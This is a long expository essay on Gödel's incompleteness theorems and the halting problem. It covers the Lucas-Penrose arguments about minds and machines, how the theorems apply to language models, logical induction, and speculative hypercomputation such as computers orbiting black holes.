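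The statistician I. J. Good raised a related objection. To show that he could beat every machine, Lucas would have to prove that he could always make the next improvement, but such a proof would tell an engineer how to build a machine that made the improvements. Lucas said his case had two levels, a strict refutation of whichever machine the mechanist proposes and a "hand-waving" argument that he could adapt the refutation to any other machine. Good's objection challenges only the second level, but without it Lucas can't draw a general conclusion about minds and machines.

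The contest also requires an idealised person. David Boyer pointed out that a machine could reproduce everything Lucas did in his life, because a life contains only finitely many actions. Lucas replied that this would only be a record of a finished life, and that the question is what a living person could still do. His reply is fair, since the machine in the contest has unlimited memory and never wears out. But it means the argument is about a mathematician with unlimited time, and nobody has observed what such a person could prove.

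### Penrose's versions

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose applied the argument to mathematicians as a community. He reasoned that because they can convince one another by proof, they must all be using equivalent algorithms if they judge truth by algorithm at all. Anyone who knew this algorithm could construct its Gödel sentence and see that the sentence was true, although the algorithm could not establish it. Penrose found it incredible that the algorithm might be too obscure for anyone to know that it is valid, because mathematicians break their arguments into steps that others can check, and do not defer to rules they can't understand.

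*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) has a version that uses programs instead of formal systems:

1. Suppose a program A contains every method mathematicians have for showing that programs never stop, and suppose we know that A is sound.
2. As in the proof of Gödel's first theorem from the halting problem, write a program D that stops only if A shows that D never stops.
3. Since A is sound, D never stops, and A cannot show this.
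4. We have just shown it, so A does not contain all our methods.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use a *knowably sound* algorithm to find mathematical truth. Under this conclusion, they could still use an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they cannot know to be sound. He argued that both are implausible. For example, he imagined engineers who train robots to do mathematics by procedures that everyone understands. The robots could study these procedures, work out which statements robots like them would ever accept as beyond doubt, and so find their own Gödel sentence. But understanding a robot's training is not enough to prove that the robot will never accept anything false.

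The same book contains another argument, which tries to do without a separate proof that the system is sound:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F proves exactly the mathematical statements I can establish.
2. I know that my methods are sound. So, if I am F, then F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. If I am F, then F′ is sound too, and it proves everything I can establish from the supposition that I am F.
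4. Since F′ is sound, its Gödel sentence is true and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just established that sentence from the supposition that I am F, so F′ should prove it.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Because F could be any formal system, Penrose inferred that human understanding is not computation and that the brain must depend on physics that no computer can simulate.

### Where critics think the arguments fail

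The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 to the step in which a person sees that G is true. He was answering an earlier version of the argument, by Ernest Nagel and James Newman, but his point applies equally to Lucas's. Gödel's proof establishes that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and M can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the person also has to know that F is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But a system that modelled everything a mathematician can do might fill millions of pages, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it was consistent. Neither the person nor M could then establish that G is true.

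Lucas answered that the mechanist must guarantee the machine's consistency. An inconsistent system proves everything, including 1 = 2, so it could not be a model of a mind. A mechanist who claims that M is a model of a mind is therefore committed to M's consistency, and Lucas can conclude that G is true. But Lucas is then relying on the mechanist's assurance. If M's consistency were added to M as an axiom, the resulting machine could also prove G. Lucas would call this a different machine because it has a new axiom, but the mechanist's assurance has given him a new premise too.

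Paul Benacerraf (1967) argued that Lucas can show at most that a person who is a machine cannot find out which machine they are. If I am a machine M, I might read M's entire program without recognising it as a description of my own reasoning, or without seeing that it is sound. Benacerraf also noted that whether I can see that a Gödel sentence is true depends on which description of the system I see. I may trust Peano arithmetic when I see its axioms, but not when I see a million lines of tangled code that list the same theorems.

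Lucas replied that Benacerraf had missed the form of the argument. In an abstract in Chalmers and Bourget's bibliography *Godelian arguments*, he calls it "a schema of disproof" for any particular version of mechanism, and says it depends on the mechanist making the first move. This works against someone who names a machine, but not against someone who thinks the mind is a machine without knowing which one. Brains had a definite structure long before anyone could describe it, so failing to specify the machine doesn't make mechanism false. Haim Gaifman, in another abstract there, concludes that if a computer does simulate all our mathematical reasoning, we cannot fully grasp how it works.

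A common objection is that human mathematicians are not consistent, so a model of them need not be either. Turing made a similar point in 1947 when he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Charlesworth's *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth* (2016) collects ten quotations from writers who doubt that human reasoning is free of error. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a flaw in 1890. The logician Martin Davis pointed out that Frege, Curry, Church, Quine and Rosser all proposed serious systems of logic that turned out to be inconsistent.

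Lucas compared human errors to the malfunctions of a machine. When people notice they have contradicted themselves, they withdraw one statement, whereas an inconsistent system goes on proving both. Penrose likewise claimed only that mathematicians are reliable about what they would accept as beyond doubt after careful checking. But a machine can also check its work and withdraw statements, and nobody has shown that checking, by people or machines, would eventually remove every error.

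A machine with inconsistent beliefs also need not assert that 1 = 2. Charlesworth imagines a colleague who once asserted that 91 is prime and later that it is not (91 = 7 × 13). Together these assertions logically imply that 4 is prime, but neither the colleague nor a machine that modelled him would draw this conclusion. Lucas's claim that an inconsistent machine does not model a mind is therefore true only of machines that derive everything their beliefs imply.

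In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers replied to Penrose's later argument that its flaw is the assumption that we know we are sound. Löb's theorem makes such knowledge difficult for a machine, but Chalmers derived a contradiction without assuming that the reasoner is a machine. His argument can be illustrated with the sentence "I will never accept this sentence." A reasoner who knew that it was sound could work out that it would never accept the sentence, since accepting it would make it false. But it would then have established the sentence, and so would accept it. If knowing one's own soundness leads to a contradiction for any reasoner, the contradiction in Penrose's argument is no evidence that we are not machines.

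Penrose answered in 1996 that he needs to trust only his judgments about Π₁ sentences, which are about numbers. "I will never accept this sentence" is about numbers only if a program determines what the reasoner accepts, so a non-mechanical reasoner could escape Chalmers's contradiction. But someone who learned that they were F could still give up their certainty that they were sound, instead of denying that they were F. This would be sensible, because few people would expect a randomly chosen program of F's size to be free of mistakes.

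Per Lindström wrote in a 2006 abstract, which Chalmers and Bourget reproduce, that people commonly agree that all these arguments are inconclusive, though it is less clear exactly why Penrose's later one is. Lucas was encouraged that his critics each rejected a different step of his argument. But an argument can fail at several steps, and Putnam's and Benacerraf's objections are compatible.

### Gödel's more careful conclusion

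Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society. He claimed that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems", or both. Diophantine problems concern whether certain polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, and "absolutely unsolvable" means that no proof the human mind could conceive would settle them.

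Gödel's reason was that nobody can consistently say of a particular system, "I see with certainty that these axioms and rules are all correct, and they contain all of mathematics." Anyone who sees that they are correct also sees that they are consistent, and the system cannot prove its own consistency. So if the mind is equivalent to a machine, there is a truth about some equations that neither can prove. A mind that could prove every such truth would not be equivalent to any machine.

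The logician Solomon Feferman, whom Charlesworth quotes, thought that Gödel stopped at "either … or" because he had no conclusive proof that the mind is not a machine, although he personally believed it. The lecture was published only after Gödel's death.

The first alternative is false by definition for a superintelligence that runs on a program. If the superintelligence is sound, there are equations it will never settle, however long it computes. Gödel left open whether human beings could settle them.

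In work published from 2016 to 2018, the philosopher Peter Koellner examined how much of this can be proved. He used formal theories that have a symbol for "someone could in principle know that …" and rules such as "whatever can be known is true." In these theories, Gödel's disjunction can be proved, but neither of its alternatives can be proved or refuted. Penrose's later argument needs a notion of truth that applies even to sentences about truth, so Koellner built another theory that includes one. In this theory, the most general version of the disjunction has no definite truth value. A restricted version can be proved, but again neither of its alternatives can be proved or refuted. New principles about knowledge might still settle the question, but these results help explain why decades of argument from Gödel's theorem have not settled it.

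William Reinhardt showed that, on similar assumptions about knowledge, nobody can know of a particular program that it lists exactly what they know. He conjectured that a reasoner could still know that *some* program does, and in 2000 Timothy Carlson proved that this is consistent. A machine can therefore know that it is a machine, and that everything it knows is true, as long as it does not know which machine it is. Benacerraf had described this possibility. In 2014 Samuel Alexander showed that a machine can know its own program if it gives up knowing that all its knowledge is true.

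Charlesworth reworked Gödel's disjunction so that it no longer requires the reasoner to be consistent. An "agent" in his theorem is anything that receives questions coded as numbers and may return answers coded as numbers. Each question gives the agent a program and asks it to choose between "this program halts" and "this program does not halt". The agent can be wrong nearly all the time, contradict itself or not answer. He proved that at least one of these statements is true of any agent:

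- No software can accurately simulate its answers.
- There is a specific halting question for which it does not choose the true answer.

If both were false, the software that simulated the agent would answer every halting question correctly, which is impossible. The agent has to choose between two options because an agent that answered "true" to every statement would be easy to simulate and would call every true statement true. Charlesworth also showed how to calculate, from any software that simulates the agent, a question the agent gets wrong or leaves unanswered.

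Charlesworth's version is a theorem, and it limits what a person can reasonably believe. Someone who is 30 per cent confident that no software can simulate a certain mathematician must be at least 70 per cent confident that the mathematician will fail some halting question. But most people would be nearly certain of that anyway, because mathematicians get tired and die. A single careless mistake is enough to make Charlesworth's second alternative true, whereas Gödel's requires some problems to be beyond any human proof.

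### A ceiling on human-level intelligence

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann accepts that human mathematicians seem to go beyond ordinary computation, but explains this without Penrose's physics. *On Super-Turing Computing Power and Hierarchies of Artificial General Intelligence Systems* (Wiedermann, 2010) models intelligent systems as machines that interact with their surroundings and keep changing indefinitely. At any moment such a system is an ordinary finite machine, but no program has to determine the whole sequence of machines it becomes.

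An equivalent model is a Turing machine that receives "advice", a string of symbols that depends only on how much input the machine has read. For halting questions about programs of up to 1,000 symbols, the advice could be whichever of those programs runs longest before stopping. The machine could use that program's running time as it would a Busy Beaver number. With suitable advice for every length, it could solve the halting problem.

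In 2012 Wiedermann used this model to argue against superintelligence. He proposed that human-level intelligence can solve at most the problems in a class called Σ₂. These have the form "is there a number *x* such that, for every number *y*, a mechanically checkable condition holds?" One example is whether there are only finitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, since this would mean that no such pairs exist beyond some number *x*.

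He illustrated the class with a machine that has a light, sometimes red and sometimes green. A problem is in Σ₂ if there is such a machine whose light eventually stays green for ever exactly when the answer is "yes". For the primes, the machine could search for pairs, turning its light red each time it found one and then green again. If there are only finitely many pairs, the light eventually stays green, but somebody watching it could never be sure that it had turned red for the last time.

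The problems that no program can solve include the halting problem. The longest running time among halting programs of a given size also grows, as the size increases, faster than any function a program can compute. Wiedermann concluded that more computing power would let future systems solve the same problems as humans faster and more reliably, but would not let even a superintelligence solve problems that are beyond humans in principle.

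The claim about computing power follows from the halting theorem, but the rest depends on the model. Wiedermann offers his limit on human intelligence as a thesis rather than a theorem. It is only an upper limit, and ordinary computers also fall below it, so it does not show that humans and machines are equal. The extra power comes entirely from the advice, and he concedes that nobody knows a realistic way to obtain that advice for a particular unsolvable problem.

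His conclusion also uses an unusually demanding sense of "superintelligence". A problem counts as within human reach if people could solve it given unlimited time, even if it took a billion years. A machine that solved it in an afternoon would not be superintelligent in Wiedermann's sense, although it would be far better than humans at cognitive work.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California presented a more recent argument at the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC). Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

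- It is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer, though it can answer "don't know".
- A group of people *trust* it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It is a *human-level reasoner* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system also has some chance of solving it.

For a system A, they construct a program that takes as input another program P and a record of A's working. It checks whether the record shows A concluding that P stops on every input. If not, it stops. If so, it runs P on the same pair of inputs, P and the record, and returns a different output from P's.

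If A is accurate, the constructed program always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P stops on every input. But A can never reach this conclusion about the constructed program. If it did, the program, given its own text and the record of A's working, would have to produce an output different from the one it produces. People who trust A can therefore prove that the program always stops, while A cannot, so by the definition A is not a human-level reasoner.

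Panigrahy and Sharan extended the result to machines with limited time. For any time limit *T*, there is a program that does not finish within *T* steps, and people who trust A have a short proof of this. A has to answer "don't know" if it runs for less than about *T* steps. Panigrahy and Sharan also relaxed the accuracy requirement, so that A's stated probabilities need only be correct to within 0.25. Under this requirement, if A always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but A never gives an answer about it.

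The proofs are short and the theorem is correct, but the contrast between people and machines comes from the definition of trust. People are allowed to assume that A is accurate, but A is not allowed to assume this. As Putnam might have pointed out, A can also prove that *if* it is accurate, the program always stops. A second AI that was allowed to assume A's accuracy could prove that the program stops just as easily as people can. If A were a perfect simulation of an accurate mathematician called Alice, colleagues who trusted her could solve a problem about her program that she could not, so Alice would not count as a human-level reasoner.

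Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the claims of Lucas and Penrose, and do not argue that human reasoning is superior. They note that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that their result does not rule out systems that have all three properties in a looser sense. If the engineers added the missing answer to A, the new system would fail on a new program built from that system, just as each of the mechanist's machines has its own Gödel sentence.

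## Reasoners that guess and revise instead of proving

The program R in the halting argument never answers the question about D because it never gives an answer that could be wrong. People and language models, the AI systems that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, do give such answers, with varying confidence, and sometimes change them. Gödel's first theorem applies only to consistent systems, so a reasoner that tolerates mistakes might seem to be exempt from it.

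Allowing a reasoner to make mistakes isn't enough by itself. Suppose R gives one final answer about every program, guessing when it has to. D still does the opposite of whatever R answers, so R is now wrong about D, whereas before it gave no answer. Guessing is more useful if the reasoner can also revise its answers or attach degrees of confidence to them.

### Whether a language model is a formal system

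Using a theory with axioms to build or describe something doesn't make that thing a formal system. Casinos use probability theory to set roulette odds, for example, but a roulette wheel has no Gödel sentence. An editorial on superintelligence in The Indian Express suggested that Gödel's theorems might limit AI. It conceded that language models rest on probability and statistics instead of formal logic, but added that these "are themselves formal systems". That doesn't show that the models are formal systems too.

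A better argument is that a language model runs on a computer, so Peano arithmetic can reproduce every step of its computation. But the model's assertions need not be theorems of Peano arithmetic. If a model answers a prompt with "221 is prime", Peano arithmetic can prove that the model gives this answer, but it can't prove that 221 is prime, because 221 = 13 × 17.

To apply Gödel's theorem to the model, we would need a system whose theorems are the statements the model asserts. We could collect every arithmetical statement that it would assert in reply to some prompt. The collection would probably contain contradictions, since models can answer a reworded question differently. Adding everything that follows logically from contradictory statements would produce an inconsistent system, which the theorem doesn't cover. Without those additions, we would just have a list, which is finite if the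 model reads and writes a limited amount of text. We don't need Gödel's theorem to show that a finite list leaves out most truths of arithmetic.

The halting theorem applies to language models because they are programs. Charlesworth's version doesn't require them to be consistent. Gödel's theorem also applies if people accept a model's proofs only when they pass a checker such as Lean. The accepted statements are then theorems of the checker's formal system, so they can't go beyond what the checker's axioms imply, although the model can still suggest new axioms.

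On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the user adamconkey argues that formal consistency has no obvious bearing on the limits of AI, since most people are intelligent without ever having heard of it. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI must prove its own consistency before it can reason well. The limits on proof still apply, though, even to people who have never heard of them.

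### Papers that apply the theorems to language models

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026), a draft, claims a much broader result. It defines a "finite syntactic system" as a finite set of symbols, starting statements and rules for rewriting them, and includes language models, legal systems and economic models. It concludes that no consistent and sufficiently expressive system of this kind can produce, unaided, the theorem that it has limits.

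Buono's reason is that each rule rewrites only text that matches its pattern, so no sequence of steps could lead to a statement about all the rules together. But with Gödel's code numbers, a system can prove many statements about its own rules, as the proof of the second theorem requires. In one example, Buono takes rules for addition, such as "replace 0 + *x* with *x*", introduces two new symbols, *a* and *b*, and notes that no rule can rewrite *a* + *b*. This shows only that the rules don't cover symbols from outside the system.

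The draft also states that a program can decide which statements a system derives, because it can list all the derivations. For a system with enough arithmetic, this makes the question only semi-decidable, meaning that the program can confirm that a statement is derivable but can't always establish that one isn't. Buono's conclusion that some statement is neither provable nor refutable is still correct for consistent systems of this kind, since Gödel proved it. The extension to language models fails because nothing ensures that their assertions are consistent.

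Other papers use the theorems to argue that language models must "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) summarises several of them. In 2024 Banerjee and colleagues appealed to Gödel to argue that a model cannot verify its answers, because its training data are incomplete. But training data are incomplete in a different sense from a formal system. They omit facts, such as the population of a village, that someone could add.

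Banerjee and colleagues also reduce detecting hallucinations to the halting problem. As with Rice's theorem, this limit doesn't apply to a detector that may leave some cases undecided. Xu and colleagues proved in the same year that no language model can learn every computable function, so each model gives wrong answers to some family of questions. This doesn't mean that a model must invent court cases or get the capital of France wrong.

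Karpowicz's theorems concern how the parts of a model combine what each has learned. Under certain conditions, the combined answer carries more confidence than the parts justify, although it may still be true. The theorems don't rely on Gödel, and Karpowicz presents his comparison with Gödel as speculation. A statistical result that he cites is more informative about everyday errors. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a model whose confidence matches how often it is right must hallucinate at a rate at least as high as the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data.

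### Computation in the limit

In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam separately studied programs that may change their answers. Such a program can deal with any halting question as follows:

1. Answer "never stops".
2. Run the program in question.
3. If it stops, change the answer to "stops".

The reasoner first answers that the program will never stop, and changes its answer if the program does stop. It therefore changes its answer at most once and is eventually right about every halting question, which no program could manage if it had to give a single final answer.

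But the reasoner cannot always tell when its answer has become right. For a program that searches for a counterexample to Pólya's conjecture, the answer "never stops" would be wrong until the search reached 906,150,257 and the reasoner corrected it. For the Goldbach search, the same answer may have been right from the start, and nothing in the procedure distinguishes the two cases until a correction comes. A program that could always tell when its answer was final would solve the halting problem. However long the reasoner has been working, infinitely many of its answers are still wrong, because infinitely many programs stop only after more steps than it has checked.

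The reasoner can compute Busy Beaver numbers in the same way. For five-state machines, it runs them all side by side and reports the longest run among those that have halted. Its answer rises in jumps to 47,176,870 and never changes again. An ordinary computer could reach that number, but only the 2024 proof showed that it was final.

Even computation in the limit doesn't solve every family of questions. One it can't solve is whether a program stops on *every* number it could receive as input. Suppose a reasoner eventually settled on the right answer for every program. We could then write a program Q that, given a number *n*, simulates the reasoner answering this question about Q itself, and stops once the reasoner answers "no" at step *n* or later. If the reasoner settled on "yes", Q would run forever on all large enough numbers. If it settled on "no", Q would stop on every number. The reasoner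 would be wrong in both cases.

The mathematician Mark Burgin and the computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic think that machines of this type overturn Gödel's result. In *From the Closed Classical Algorithmic Universe to an Open World* (2012), they describe "inductive Turing machines", which don't have to halt. The result is whatever output eventually stops changing. They claim that the first incompleteness theorem is true for ordinary algorithms but "becomes false" for inductive ones, because a hierarchy of these machines can decide every statement of arithmetic.

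The simplest inductive machines, like the procedures Gold and Putnam described, eventually give the right answer about every Π₁ sentence, including the Gödel sentence of any formal system. Burgin needs more powerful machines for the rest of arithmetic. These in effect start from the final answers of weaker machines, though nobody could tell when those answers had become final.

All of this is consistent with Gödel's theorem. An output that may still change is not a proof that a program can check. The theorem applies only to systems whose axioms a program can list, and Burgin's machines drop that condition.

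Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic also argue that ordinary technology already goes beyond Turing machines, because operating systems and the internet produce results without halting. But Turing's original machines also ran without halting, and doing so adds no power by itself. The extra power comes from counting the final output as the result even when nobody can tell that it is final, whereas someone reading a screen has to use whatever is there at the time.

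### A market in unproved statements

Computation in the limit first answers "never stops" both for a program nobody has examined and for the Goldbach search. Degrees of confidence would be more informative, but ordinary probability theory can't supply them for mathematics. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. Then this can be proved, so 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies it. A reasoner that obeyed the rule would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating anything.

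*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method for assigning probabilities to statements before proofs are available. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means 70 per cent confidence. Meanwhile, a slow process lists a few more theorems of some formal system each day.

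A trader is a program that takes the prices so far as input and outputs what to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. A trader's possible gains and losses are the ones it would have under any valuation of its shares that the theorems listed so far allow. It exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not.

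Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has risked at most $5 by then. After that, it gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from statements that the system never proves or disproves. If a market based on ZFC priced the continuum hypothesis at 20 cents and its negation at 30 cents, a trader could buy one share of each for 50 cents. ZFC proves that one of the two is true, so the pair is worth $1.

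A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any formal system, a program can produce prices that meet this criterion. The program simulates the traders, adding more each day, limits their budgets and combines them into one large trader. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain by trading.

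Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. Consider the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". At 49 cents it is true, so traders should buy, and at 50 cents it is false, so they should sell. The definition therefore requires a trader's orders to change gradually with the price, so that between buying and selling there is a price at which the trader does neither. If there is one such statement for each day, their prices approach 50 cents and end up so close that no efficient trader can profit by predicting which side of it they will fall on.

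### What the prices eventually reflect

Every price in such a market converges. If a price kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. For similar reasons, the price of every provable statement approaches $1, that of every refutable statement approaches $0, and the final prices obey the laws of probability.

A program that waited for proofs could do some of this, but a market that meets the criterion, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a logical inductor, also learns to trust theorems before they are proved. Suppose an efficient program produces one theorem a day, and the proofs get longer so quickly that proving the theorems falls further and further behind. As the days pass, the inductor's confidence in each new theorem on the day it appears still approaches 100 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H.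 Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

The inductor's probabilities are also calibrated in a limited sense. When an efficient program lists statements that the system can prove or disprove, about 80 per cent of those assigned a probability of about 80 per cent are true in the long run, provided that the proportion converges. For digits of π that are too hard to calculate in time, the probability the inductor assigns to a given digit being 7 approaches 10 per cent, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance.

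Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but an inductor based on Peano arithmetic can become confident in a bounded version of it. On day *n*, the inductor assigns a probability to the claim that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most *f*(*n*) symbols. Here *f* can be any function that a program can compute, however fast it grows, such as a tower of *n* 10s. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this probability approaches 100 per cent as the days pass, long before anyone could check all the proofs up to that length. The same inductor can learn to trust ZFC in this way.

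The inductor also trusts its own future judgment, in a sense. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later be more than 95 per cent confident in a statement, it is at least 95 per cent confident now. It avoids the obstacle in Löb's theorem because its trust is approximate and allows exceptions for self-referential statements.

However, the inductor's confidence that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of *any* length never approaches 100 per cent. That statement is independent of Peano arithmetic, and the final price of every independent statement lies strictly between zero and $1. The continuum hypothesis has such a price in a market based on ZFC, but that price doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true. Similarly, if a program never stops but the system can't prove it, the inductor comes to expect that the program won't stop within any computable length of time, yet always leaves some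 chance that it will stop one day.

Gold and Putnam's method does settle on "never stops" for such programs, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the two methods cannot be combined in general. No program can refine its probabilities so that they both end up logically coherent and approach certainty in every true statement of the form "every number has this property" as confirming cases accumulate.

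Logical induction also takes too long to run to be useful, and its inventors call it "ultimately impractical". An unlimited reasoner could ignore the running time, but other weaknesses would remain. A logical inductor would still meet the criterion if we set all its prices to zero on day 23, because the guarantees concern what happens eventually. No program can calculate, for every statement and degree of accuracy, when the price will be that close to its final value. If one could, the reasoner could use it to tell provable statements from unprovable ones.

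### Evidence for Goldbach's conjecture and for Pólya's

Mathematicians have long judged unproved conjectures without any such market, partly by testing cases. Goldbach's conjecture has been confirmed up to 4 × 10^18, more than four billion times the first counterexample to Pólya's conjecture. But the number of confirmed cases is weak evidence by itself. If *n* cases have passed and we know nothing else, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* will pass too. This probability is about one half when *m* equals *n*, and it falls toward zero as *m* grows without limit.

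The case for Goldbach's conjecture is much stronger than this because larger even numbers have more chances to be a sum of two primes. There are 6 ways to write 100 as such a sum, 28 ways for 1,000, 127 for 10,000 and 5,402 for 1,000,000. Near a large number *N*, about one number in ln *N* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If primes were scattered at random with this frequency, an even number *N* would have about *N*/(2(ln *N*)²) such pairs. For a million, the estimate is about 2,600, which is too low partly because it ignores that nearly all primes are odd. For 4 × 10^18, the estimate is about 10^15 pairs, and a counterexample of that size would have none.

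This reasoning explains why small numbers are the most likely counterexamples, and the search has already covered those. The reasoning is not a proof, because primes aren't random and some unknown pattern could remove all the pairs for one particular number.

Pólya's conjecture never had this advantage. The conjecture is that, among the numbers up to any *n* greater than 1, those with an odd number of prime factors are never outnumbered by the rest. Their usual lead grows roughly like the square root of *n*, but so do the swings in that lead, so the conjecture doesn't become safer as *n* increases. A search of the first 900 million numbers would have found only confirmations. Yet Albert Ingham found theoretical reasons to doubt the conjecture in 1942, and Brian Haselgrove proved it false in 1958 without finding a counterexample. He estimated that one would turn up near 1.8 × 10^361. R. Sherman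 Lehman found a far smaller one, 906,180,359, in 1960, and Minoru Tanaka identified the smallest in 1980.

### Whether confidence can amount to knowledge

Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true and a reasoner is 99.99 per cent confident of it, for good reasons but without a proof. On one view, the reasoner knows it. We say that people know the Sun will rise tomorrow, though they have no proof. Even proofs leave room for doubt, as Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem shows. If knowledge requires only truth and very good evidence, a reasoner could know many things that its axioms don't imply, including that certain programs never stop.

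The opposite view is that high probability is never enough for knowledge. Many philosophers deny that someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million knows before the draw that the ticket will lose, even though the probability of losing is 99.9999 per cent. Confidence also weakens when statements are combined. A reasoner that is 99.9 per cent sure of each of 1,000 unrelated conjectures should be about 37 per cent sure that all of them are true. A thousand proofs from sound axioms can be joined into one proof with no such loss.

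The first view is reasonable for Goldbach's conjecture, where the evidence includes an explanation of why counterexamples become less likely. But premise 2 still fails. Suppose the reasoner claims to know something whenever its confidence passes 99.99 per cent. If its claims about halting are never wrong, it is a program like R, so there is a true statement about halting that it will never claim to know. If it answers every halting question, some of its answers are wrong. Changing the threshold changes which questions it misses or gets wrong, but no threshold lets it answer every halting question correctly.

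## Whether any physical machine could compute more than a Turing machine

Gold and Putnam's procedure eventually gives the right answer to every halting question, but the reasoner can't always tell when an answer has become final. The reasoner would know the answer was final if it could complete infinitely many steps and then look at the answer. A machine that could do this would have unlimited computing power in a stronger sense than before.

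### Infinitely many steps in two seconds

Suppose a reasoner has a machine that takes one second for its first step, half a second for the next, a quarter of a second for the one after that, and so on. After *n* steps it has been running for 2 − 1/2^(*n*−1) seconds, so it completes infinitely many steps within two seconds. The reasoner connects the machine to a lamp, which is off, and programs it to search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and switch the lamp on if it finds one. If the lamp is still off after two seconds, the conjecture is true. The same method can determine, for any ordinary program, whether it stops.

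The idea of completing infinitely many steps is not contradictory. When the philosopher Alice Ambrose called it logically impossible to run through all the digits of π, Bertrand Russell replied in 1936 that he would have called it "medically impossible". But the result has to settle down. In 1954 James Thomson imagined a lamp that someone switches on or off at every step. His description does not determine whether the lamp is on at the end. The halting machine avoids this problem because it changes its lamp at most once.

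The physical difficulties are much worse. The fortieth step would last less than two trillionths of a second, in which light travels about half a millimetre, and that distance halves with every further step. So the working parts would have to shrink without limit, even though a program that never stops may need more and more memory.

### A computer outside a black hole

Relativity suggests a way to learn the result of an endless computation without speeding up the computer. An astronaut who flies at 99.5 per cent of the speed of light ages one year for every ten that pass on Earth, so a computer on Earth can run for ten years during one year of the astronaut's life. No finite factor is enough to solve the halting problem, but in some spacetimes the factor would be infinite.

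In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, named after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth, a computer can run forever by its own clock, while an observer needs only a finite time to reach a place where signals from the computer's entire history can arrive. The observer sets the computer to search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and to send a signal if it finds one, then travels to that place. If no signal has arrived by then, the conjecture is true.

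Einstein's equations allow an observer who falls into an idealised rotating black hole to receive signals from the whole infinite future of a computer orbiting outside. Such a black hole has two horizons, and nothing that crosses the outer one can get back out. The observer reaches the inner one in a finite time by their own clock, and all the signals can have arrived by then. In 2002 Gábor Etesi and István Németi worked out a version of this scheme in detail. Tidal forces need not kill the observer, because they are gentle near the horizons of a large enough black hole.

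Other objections are harder to answer:

- All the light that ever falls into the black hole would reach the observer in a finite time, with its energy rising without limit near the inner horizon. Many physicists expect this radiation to destroy the inner horizon in any real black hole. Even without other radiation, a signal sent late enough would arrive as an extremely brief and violent flash.
- The computer has to run forever, with unlimited memory and energy. If it has even a tiny fixed chance of error each year, it will almost certainly make an error eventually.
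- Black holes probably evaporate. One with the mass of the Sun would take about 10^67 years, which is a long time but not an infinite one.
- The observer can't send the answer back out, so nobody outside ever learns it.

In *Gödel and Physics*, the cosmologist John Barrow concludes that the structure of spacetime as a whole determines what computers can ultimately do. Mathematicians can't establish that structure by proof, because it is a fact about the world. The known objections make a working black-hole computer very unlikely, but no theorem of logic rules it out.

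### The halting problem for oracles

Even a machine that worked perfectly would leave some questions open. Suppose the reasoner has a halting oracle, a device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program stops. Turing introduced oracles in his 1939 paper. A program that can consult the oracle can settle Goldbach's conjecture with one question. For any number *n*, it can also find out whether a pair of primes that differ by 2 exists beyond *n*, by asking whether a search for such a pair stops.

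To find out whether there are infinitely many pairs, the program could query the oracle about each *n* in turn and stop if it reached one with no pairs beyond it. But if there are infinitely many, it will run forever. The reasoner now needs to know whether a program *with an oracle* stops, and its oracle answers only questions about ordinary programs. It also can't write a program that determines this in every case, because Turing's proof works for programs with an oracle too. If one of them correctly predicted whether every such program stops, another could run it and do the opposite of what it predicted.

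A stronger oracle could answer these questions, but programs that used it would have their own halting problem, which would need a third oracle, and so on. Together, the oracles at all the finite levels settle every statement of arithmetic. A program that can consult them all has another halting problem, so the hierarchy continues through the infinite ordinals and has no top. An oracle for all of arithmetic would still leave the continuum hypothesis open.

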